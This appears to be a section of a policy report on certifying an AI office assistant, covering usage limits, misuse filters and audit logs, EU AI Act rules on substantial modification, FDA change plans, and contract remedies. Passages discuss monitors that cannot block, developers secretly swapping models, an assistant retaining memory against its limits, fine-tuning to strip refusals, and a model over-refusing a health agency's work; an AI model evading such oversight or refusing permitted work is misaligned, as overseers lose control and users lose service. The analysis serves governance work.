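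### Who can enforce each limit

Developers and customers have six main instruments for controlling use:

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | If the developer can't see the use |
|---|---|---|
| Published usage policy | The developer, by closing accounts | It depends on someone reporting a breach |
| Negotiated clause | Either party, in court | It still binds the customer, but a breach is hard to prove |
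| Behavioural licence on open weights | The licensor, in court | This is the normal situation, and the developer can't recall the copies |
| Vetting of users | The developer, before it grants access | The developer has to trust its first judgement |
| Automated filter | Whoever runs it | The customer can run it, but may ignore the results |
| Logs open to audit | An auditor with access | The auditor needs the customer's permission and perhaps a security clearance |

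A behavioural licence lets people use a model's weights on condition that they avoid certain uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, bans military uses, although in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. In the same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on a Llama model. Meta could say that it had not authorised this use, but it could not switch the model off.

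Vetting lets a developer offer different limits to different customers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). A customer that passes vetting can still change its plans or hire someone careless, so vetting works best when access expires and the customer has to apply again.

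On a classified network, most of these instruments depend on the customer. The defence department's version of Claude came with a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block anything. Anthropic could not read the scores, so only people on the customer's side could learn from them that the customer had broken the rules. A developer in that position can honestly certify that the customer has signed a use limit, but not that the customer keeps to it. An outsider would need confirmation of compliance from an inspector who has the necessary clearance and some independence from the people using the system.

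The enclaves in line 7 could create a similar problem in an ordinary office, because the developer may be unable to read what staff type unless the software inside them sends out a record. The developer and the employer have to decide before signing which records leave the enclave and who receives them.

### How many alarms a filter raises

An automated filter looks like the obvious way to stop staff from ranking one another with the assistant. Suppose the 5,000 staff make 20 requests each per day, or 100,000 in total, and 10 of these are attempts at ranking. The filter catches 99% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Each day it produces:

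- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Although the filter is right 99% of the time, only about one alarm in a hundred is for a forbidden request. Permitted requests are so much more common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber all the forbidden ones. At three minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 50 hours a day, the work of roughly seven people.

If the filter blocked requests automatically, it would save the reviewers' time, but it would also refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, one for every five employees, and people would find another tool. Similar refusals caused trouble for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to adapt the service to the agency's work.

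The filter also misses an average of one forbidden request every ten working days, so about 50 attempts at ranking would get through over 24 months, or about 500 working days. The word "never" in the original second line would probably be false within the first month, even with a filter this accurate.

#### Improving the odds

A slower, more careful check of the flagged requests can reduce false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones a day, and reviewing them takes three hours a day instead of 50. However, about three forbidden requests now get through each working week. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but when one check misclassifies a request, the other often will too.

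Applying the filter only where ranking is likely usually helps more. Suppose 500 requests a day contain appraisals of more than one person, including all 10 forbidden requests. The original filter would then raise about 10 true alarms and 5 false ones. In practice it would do worse, because these requests are the hardest to judge, unlike, say, a letter about parking spaces. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the permitted appraisal requests, it would raise 98 false alarms a day, still far fewer than 1,000. This narrower filter would also miss a manager who handles one appraisal at a time and compares the results herself.

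Improving the filter cannot help when a permitted request and a forbidden one are identical, as with the manager's table. Someone then has to look at the surrounding events, and logs make that possible.

Reading logs at random is inefficient, though. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one, by the 3/n rule. An auditor should instead start with decisions about promotion or redundancy and check whether the managers responsible had asked the assistant about the people concerned. Only the employer has the records needed for this check.

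Function creep can affect logs too. A record of everything staff type could help an employer find out who works slowly or who is drafting a complaint. If the employer used the log to assess performance, it could rank staff using the control meant to prevent ranking. The certificate should limit what the employer may do with the log, and someone the staff trust should be able to check that the employer keeps to those limits.

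### The certificate's line on use

The new second line divides the promise between the developer and the employer, and both have to sign it:

> 2. The assistant is for drafting and summarising. Nobody may use it to rank staff or to score them for comparison. *The developer* will not widen these uses without the employer's written consent, and will not advertise or add features for ranking. The harness will open only one person's appraisal per session. A filter will check for pasted appraisals of more than one person and send anything it flags to the employer. *The employer* will tell managers about the rule and review each flagged request within five working days. It will keep a log that the assistant cannot read, and will use the log only to check compliance with this certificate. Every six months, an auditor acceptable to staff representatives will compare the log with decisions on promotion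 and redundancy.

The developer can keep its part of the promise because it controls its own software and advertising. It can't discipline a manager or see why someone lost a job, so only the employer can promise the rest. Neither part guarantees that ranking will never happen. A manager can still open twenty appraisals in twenty sessions and write down a mark for each, but the auditor can see from the log that she did so in one afternoon and ask her why.

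## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to set out when a changed AI system needs a new approval, so suppose the employer in the example is in the EU. If the auditor finds that managers have been using the assistant to rank staff, the employer has broken its promise and may also have become the assistant's legal provider under the Act, with duties that normally fall on the company that built the system.

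### Intended purpose

Of the AI systems the Act permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest requirements. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, or the recruitment and management of workers. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements, or have an outside body do it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider must then declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

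Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines will not be binding, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November.

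An assistant for drafting and summarising is normally not high-risk, and line 2 of the certificate forbids the developer from advertising it for ranking. The developer's other sales material has to match, because a web page that recommends the product for "every personnel task" could undo the exclusion.

The manager's request for a table of twenty people's strengths and weaknesses is harder to classify. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a preparatory task. According to a legal update on Mondaq, the draft guidelines would let an exempt system refer a person to relevant data, but not give a specific recommendation or evaluation. The exemption never applies to profiling, which includes assessing someone's personal characteristics. Human involvement does not change a system's classification, even if a director makes the final decision. The table could therefore count as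 a high-risk use even though the manager regards it as a summary.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system goes on the market or into service, that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

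A high-risk system that undergoes such a change counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Suppose a recruitment tool learns from recruiters' corrections. Its provider might document that accuracy can vary between 85% and 92%, and that accuracy for male and female applicants will differ by less than two percentage points. If the tool stays within those limits as it learns, it needs no new assessment. If the gap reaches five points, the provider can no longer rely on the exception.

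This approach comes from EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* treats a modified product as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. This applies only if someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. Replacing a worn saw blade with an identical one is a repair, but fitting a motor that runs the blade twice as fast probably makes the saw a new product. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. From January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition legally binding.

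The *Blue Guide* also lets manufacturers skip tests of anything the modification did not affect. This helps with a saw, because an engineer can usually tell that a new motor has not changed the handle. It helps much less with a language model because, as Usama and Qadir found, an update can change behaviour it was not meant to affect.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes on a provider's duties in any of these cases:

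- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last case requires no technical change. An organisation could become the provider of a high-risk system by buying a general-purpose chatbot and using it to sift CVs. It would then need a conformity assessment for the model, even though it has never seen the training data.

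The Act therefore requires the original provider to help by providing information and technical access. A July 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, specifies this help in more detail and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for withholding it, according to Legal 500. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and Line 2 might serve as such a statement. But CERRE points out that a separate duty to assist, which applies to component suppliers, has no such exception, so it is unclear how far the statement would protect the developer.

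CERRE also finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The developer could therefore keep certifying an assistant without knowing that its customer had become a provider by modifying it. A certificate has to include a requirement that customers report modifications to the developer.

### A recruitment tool and four smaller changes

CERRE uses a hypothetical retailer to show where the definition becomes uncertain. The retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, which the vendor has assessed for entry-level shop jobs. It then uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the vendor anticipated all these changes in its first assessment, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

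CERRE then considers smaller changes:

| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | The tool still ranks outside applicants | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The data is of the same kind | Routine if planned and within limits, otherwise unclear |
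| The retailer changes the score weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings | Unclear unless the assessment covered those settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned the upgrade | Substantial unless planned |

The definition's wording suggests that using the tool for every job is a substantial modification, because hiring a regional manager is a different purpose from hiring for an entry-level shop job. But CERRE considers it unclear how far a purpose has to expand within a single listed use before the change counts. Replacing the model is the clearest of the four cases, and the vendor remains responsible because it made the change. In the other three, the retailer would become the provider if the modification were found to be substantial.

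Whether a customer's change requires a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote the first one. Testing the tool for every kind of job and every permitted setting costs the vendor more at the start but lets customers make more changes later. A narrow assessment costs less but leaves customers with the risk of needing a new one. Buyers should therefore ask which changes the assessment covers.

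Providers often test an updated model by giving it to some randomly chosen users and comparing the results. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE finds it unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as deployment of a modified system. Either way, any of the employer's staff in the trial would be using an uncertified model.

CERRE recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Its proposed categories cover changes to the model, to tools and standing instructions, to safeguards, and to human oversight. Routine updates would generally not count, but CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change. Companies that gave support or input to the project, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would benefit from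 a lenient rule on updates. The periodic checks would limit that leniency, and line 6 of the certificate already applies the same idea.

Article 96 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission planned them for 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No draft seems to have appeared by late November, although Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was by then consulting on another item from the same plan, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

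### Systems with no approved starting point

The test for a substantial modification compares a system with the version its provider assessed. A general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk has no such version, because the Act does not require a conformity assessment for it. The only question for its customer is whether its purpose has changed enough to make it high-risk.

CERRE describes a case very close to the example. A company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Its personnel department ranks job applicants by hand, but some of the staff there use the assistant to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If it does, a great many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems, but if it doesn't, function creep of the kind described earlier could continue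 for years without triggering an assessment.

An organisation also can't avoid classification by splitting the work among several systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. If one tool summarised appraisals and another sorted the summaries, regulators would assess them together.

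#### Choosing changes that stay under the line

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examine how companies might avoid obligations under the Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to look for cheaper options. A deployer might adjust a high-risk system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system. A provider might define its system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that any customer who uses the system for something else takes over the provider's duties.

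These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing such things so far. The prediction about prompts is plausible, though, because Davidson and colleagues' survey showed that a few solved examples in a prompt can greatly improve performance. Under CERRE's typology, revised standing instructions that unlock new capabilities could count as a substantial modification.

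### A compute test for modified models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that people build with them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes another company's model. The Commission tried to fill this gap with non-binding guidelines, which CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* dates to 18 July 2025.

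Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that the Act associates with the most capable models. The Commission assumes that this has happened if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification, such as the new training data, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

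For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Hardly any fine-tuning uses close to that much compute, and fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes little.

The one-third compute threshold is useful for deciding who should write documentation, because a company that uses a third of the original compute has in effect trained a new model. But it is a poor guide to whether a model has become more dangerous. If the developer's only evidence for the capability ceiling is that it has used less than a third of the original compute since the last test, the employer should not accept that evidence.

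### Dates that reward an unchanged design

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The example certificate runs from December 2026 to December 2028, so both dates fall within its term.

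High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. Suppose two vendors sell the same recruitment tool, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. Only the second vendor has to meet the high-risk requirements at launch. If the first vendor then finds that its tool underrates older applicants, a thorough fix might count as a significant change and subject the whole tool to those requirements. The vendor might decide that a smaller fix, or none, is cheaper.

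The Omnibus's recitals provide for judging this by type and model, which suggests that the first vendor could keep selling new copies of the old design. A buyer told that a product "has not changed since 2027" should therefore ask whether it has ever had a conformity assessment, because the vendor may have left it unchanged to avoid one.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed alternative to assessing each change after someone proposes it. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

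- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes in enough detail for someone to test each one.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper illustrated the idea with hypothetical software that detects when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan permits retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer then finds that retraining would also let the software predict instability 15 minutes ahead. That might save lives, but it is a new claim that the plan does not cover, so the manufacturer needs another review. The example certificate also needs to require a review in such cases, since an improvement can push the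 system above the certificate's ceiling.

A real example is Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to show medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its 2021 action plan for medical AI highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. The case shows that a regulator can approve future changes to a particular product, not that the later versions were as good as the first.

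There is little public evidence on that. A manufacturer records a change made under the plan in its own quality files and does not send the FDA a new submission, so outsiders may never see the test results. A certificate can correct this by requiring the developer to give each result to the customer.

US law guards against gradual drift in one respect. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan, it must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each new device could build on the accumulated changes of the last.

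The method is harder to apply to an office assistant. Caption Guidance has one task, and specialists can judge whether its images are usable. An assistant has thousands of uses, so no list of tests could cover them all. But the example certificate contains only one capability claim, and a plan can include a pass mark for it.

### California's rule for frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the developer to decide when a changed model must be treated as a new one. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million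 must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a report. They can choose a convenient threshold, and the law requires no outside audit of that choice, but customers can read the threshold and compare it with what the developer does.

A transparency report does not require the developer to wait for anyone's approval. The risks that large developers must assess are also far greater than the employer's, involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An update that raised the assistant's score from 8% to 25% would break the certificate, but the developer could reasonably judge that it did not affect the risk of such a catastrophe.

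### Whether a fixed system is a safe one

Security engineers have a serious objection to such certificates. Software always turns out to have faults, attackers look for them, and engineers can't repair a system they aren't allowed to change. If a criminal found a way to make the assistant reveal staff files, a promise not to change the harness would help them by preventing a fix.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Act may not cover an assistant that staff use only through a browser, but if they use an app installed on their computers, it could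 cover both the app and the remote computing the app relies on.

The Act also offers a way to fix a product without reopening its approval. According to its recitals, a security update that reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new functions. CERRE describes draft guidance for judging updates by whether they create new ways to attack the product or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. These are sensible tests for any update, because a hurried fix can introduce a new vulnerability.

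The objection defeats a promise that nothing will change, but it is weaker against a promise about how changes happen, if the procedure is quick enough. The example certificate's procedure is currently too slow, because line 3 requires 30 days' notice before any change to the harness. If the developer released a repair sooner, the assistant would lose access to files under line 6, and the employer's software would reject its answers under line 7. Staff would have to choose between using an assistant with a known flaw and having no assistant.

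A developer could exploit an exception for repairs by describing a new feature as a security fix. The exception therefore has to exclude new functions, and a full test has to follow each repair.

### Five changes to the assistant

Someone who has to decide whether a change can go ahead can work through these steps:

1. Check whether people will use the system for something new. If the new use is on the Act's high-risk list or the certificate forbids it, stop.
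2. If the system is already high-risk, check whether the conformity assessment planned the change. If it didn't, and the change affects compliance, carry out a new assessment.
3. Check whether the change breaks any other line of the certificate. If so, the parties need a new certificate.
4. Decide whether the change can wait. If it can, give notice and run the full test first. If it is an urgent repair, run a short test, release it and complete the full test afterwards.

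For the assistant, which is not high-risk at the start, the procedure gives these results:

| Change | Under the AI Act | Under the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions | No new assessment | Short test, then release |
| Repairing a security hole in the tool that opens documents | No new assessment | Short test, release, full test afterwards |
| Moving to the next version of the model | No new assessment of the assistant | 30 days' notice and a full test |
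| Adding a tool that runs code | No new assessment | Forbidden by line 5, so a new certificate |
| Using summaries of appraisals to choose whom to promote | The employer may become the provider of a high-risk system | Forbidden if the summaries serve to rank or score staff |

Adding the tool for running code would not make the assistant a new system under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include skill at hacking. Yet this change is probably the one most likely to push the assistant over its cybersecurity ceiling. A developer can therefore comply with the law on modifications and still violate the certificate.

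The short test should still catch a large jump in ability. Suppose the developer runs 60 fresh tasks and stops the release if the assistant solves ten or more. If the assistant's true score is still 8%, the test wrongly stops the release about 2% of the time. If a change has raised the score to 30%, the test catches it about 99% of the time. But if the score has risen only to 20%, the test misses the increase about one time in five, so the full test still has to follow.

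The eighth line is the change-control plan:

> 8. The developer may correct spelling and layout in the standing instructions, and repair security holes in the harness, without the 30 days' notice in line 3. Such a change may not alter the weights, add a function or raise a limit. Before releasing it, the developer will run 60 fresh tasks from the cybersecurity test, and will not release it if the assistant solves ten or more. The developer will tell the employer on the day of release, run the full test within ten working days and give the employer the results. Until then, the employer may accept the new version's digests under lines 6 and 7. If the full test is late or the score reaches 20%, the employer will cancel the assistant's credential. The developer will not try out other versions on the employer's staff. Before the employer uses the assistant for any new purpose, it will tell the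 developer and the two will agree a new certificate.

For up to ten working days after a repair, staff may be using a version that has passed only the short test. If the employer considers that too risky, it can refuse the new digests and do without the assistant until the full test is finished.

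## Contract terms that make a broken promise costly

If a developer breaks a commitment, the harshest consequence under the certificate's first eight lines is that the assistant loses access to the employer's files. A remedy has to be harsher than that, and it has to suit the kind of commitment broken, because a misleading statement, a failed guarantee and a broken promise call for different remedies.

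### Facts, warranties and promises

A statement of present fact is true or false on the day the developer signs it. If testers had reached 15% on 1 December 2026 but the developer wrote 8%, the developer misled the employer into signing, and the employer may be able to cancel the contract and claim damages.

A warranty here means a guarantee that something will stay true for a stated time. If it stops being true during that time, the developer is responsible even if it did nothing wrong. Lawyers also use the word for guarantees about the present, so the contract should give the dates. A promise to do or not do something is narrower, because only the developer's own conduct can break it.

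| Part of the certificate | Kind of commitment | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1, the 8% result | Statement of fact | The testers actually reached 15% |
| Line 1, the 20% ceiling | Warranty | A tester reaches 23% by a new method |
| Line 2, permitted uses | Promises by both parties | The employer ignores flagged requests |
| Line 3, notice and new test | Promise | The developer swaps the model secretly |
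| Line 4, weights | Promise | The developer hides a theft |
| Line 5, list of tools | Warranty | A supplier adds a function to a listed tool |
| Line 5, reports and repeat tests | Promises by both parties | The IT department doesn't report a new program |
| Lines 6 and 7, self-modification and identity | Promises | The assistant keeps its memory for a month |
| Line 8, repairs | Permission with conditions | The developer adds a feature as a "repair" |

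The list of tools works best as a warranty because a supplier can change a tool without telling the developer, and the developer's good intentions would not protect the employer.

### A policy that its author can rewrite

Developers can rewrite a published safety policy as freely as their usage policies, even though it may read like a promise. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

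Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge and commits the company to delay in only two situations. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and will do so until it matches them.

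Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

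Critics can reply that a pledge to pause is most valuable when competitors are close behind and pausing is expensive, which is when the new version allows Anthropic to continue. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that it would probably struggle to achieve some later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would help by then.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

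Anthropic can change its policy without a customer's consent, whatever its reasons. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It had issued four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in a later edition of the policy. Changing the certificate, by contrast, would require the employer's signature, so the developer couldn't drop a promise on its own when keeping it became expensive.

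### Keeping the approved version in service

The contract should first state that it overrides the developer's standard terms. Otherwise, a standard term that lets the developer update its service at any time might cancel the negotiated terms. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the GSA kept such a rule in its final clause, although suppliers objected because many had expected to rely on their own commercial terms.

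A *pinned version* is a named model version that the provider says it will serve unchanged, which gives the employer a fixed object to test. But the provider can apply this promise to the weights alone and remain free to change filters, standing instructions and the software that runs the model. The contract should therefore identify the version by the digests that the developer records for lines 6 and 7.

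A notice-of-change clause gives the employer time to react. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that vendors may substitute a model, widen its access to customer information or turn on new features after approval, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft, would have required some notices to explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations. However, the seven-day deadline ran from the day the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that didn't look for changes might never have to report one.

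Suppliers can also limit a notice clause by defining "change" narrowly. The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The version for high-risk systems (European Commission, 2025) largely repeats the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes planned changes. If the employer's contract required notice only of substantial modifications, the developer could probably add a tool for running code without telling the employer.

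The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk, which would suit the assistant better. It still needs adapting. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the official commentary does little to explain how buyers should apply the clauses.

*Right to retest and refuse.* Notice is of little use if the employer can't test the new version before losing access to the old one. In its March draft, the GSA asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer both versions side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Two full-time testers could do about 340 hours of work in 30 days, less than the 400 that line 1 allows. Completing 400 hours in 15 days would take five testers.

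The draft also let the government keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to train a model specifically to pass them. Under the final clause, according to Legal 500, if an outside provider retires a model, the contractor need only make its best efforts to provide the successor. A buyer that refuses the successor may have no assistant, so a right to refuse should come with a period in which the old version keeps running.

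*Retirement date.* The employer needs the approved version for 24 months, but providers often retire models sooner. Anthropic released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and retired it a year later. In April 2025, less than two months after launching a preview of GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the preview from its developer service, and it did so in July. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppliers weaken retirement clauses by excluding previews, or by saying only that they don't expect to retire a model before a certain date, rather than promising to run it until then.

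### Access for auditors

An audit clause lets someone check whether the supplier is keeping its other promises, but suppliers usually narrow the clause to protect trade secrets. According to Crowell, the GSA's June draft excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. The final clause requires an audit trail for systems that reason or act in several steps. According to MeriTalk, this covers a summary of the recorded steps, not the model's internal reasoning.

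Line 4 allows the employer's tester to fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's computers. A trade-secret exception could prevent this, so the exception should forbid removing the weights but not testing them. The contract should also prevent the developer from blocking an unfavourable result. Anthropic's RSP requires outside review only in some circumstances, but it has a useful rule. Reviewers of the company's risk reports must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the company handled the review.

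### Agreed damages and the size of the penalty

Agreed damages are a sum the parties fix in advance for a particular breach. Without them, the employer has to prove its loss. If the developer secretly installed a model that scored 30% on the hacking test and nobody misused it, the employer might be able to prove little loss, even though it had run a risk it paid to avoid.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a secret change is worth $2 million to the developer. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed that gain:

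| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter the change |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $20 million |
| 50% | More than $4 million |
| 90% | More than about $2.2 million |

Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, and courts in several EU countries can reduce an excessive one. An employer would struggle to justify a $20 million sum by arguing that it catches only one breach in ten.

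Large penalties also make honest developers charge more. If a developer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying for a breach it didn't commit, a $20 million penalty adds $200,000 to the contract's expected cost, while a $2.2 million penalty adds $22,000.

A smaller penalty is enough if the gain builds up gradually. Suppose the $2 million comes from running a cheaper model for 24 months, or about $83,000 a month, and the employer has a 10% chance of detecting the change each month. If detection ends the gain, a penalty above about $830,000 makes each further month of cheating unprofitable. The larger figures apply when the developer gets the whole benefit at once, for example by skipping an expensive test.

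Liability caps can make damages too small to deter a developer from breaking its promise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have limited their total liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For an employer paying $25 per person per month for 5,000 staff, that cap would be about $1.5 million. A developer that stood to gain $2 million immediately from breaking its promise would still profit even if the employer were certain to catch it.

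The GSA clause has a narrower cap. FedScoop reports that if the government ends a contract for cause, the clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. The June draft also made the contractor liable for these costs only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice. That chance to fix the problem is fair for accidents, but a developer that had secretly changed a model could restore the original when the customer noticed and keep what it had gained from the change.

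The employer can increase the penalty without raising its own claim by requiring the developer to report any breach to every other affected customer. If 100 customers had similar contracts and could each claim $1.5 million, the developer would face claims totaling $150 million after one of them discovered the change.

### Indemnities and deposited weights

An indemnity makes the developer pay when a third party brings a claim against the employer. If the assistant helped someone steal personnel files, for instance, the staff might sue the employer, and the developer would cover the cost. Providers' standard indemnities mainly cover claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The employer should ask for one that covers harm resulting from a breach of the certificate, and check whether the liability cap applies to it.

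Depositing the weights with a third party, known as escrow, could keep the approved version available if the developer went out of business. It would also let a tester confirm later which weights the developer had certified. Suppliers usually allow release only in specific events, such as bankruptcy. Running the assistant from the deposited weights would also require the harness, suitable hardware and permission to use them.

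Escrow creates another copy of the model that could be stolen, a risk that is hard to justify for an office assistant. The employer could instead ask for a deposit of the digests and test records, and plan to switch suppliers in an emergency. The GSA clause supports switching by requiring contractors to help the government export its data in open or standard formats, but a customer that switches can't keep the model it approved.

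### Losses that the contract may not cover

Many of the people a broken promise could harm never signed the contract. If an employee used the assistant to attack a hospital, the hospital would generally have no claim under the certificate. It would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and might have to prove that the assistant made the attack possible. Staff are also outsiders to the contract unless it gives them rights, even though line 2 exists largely to protect them.

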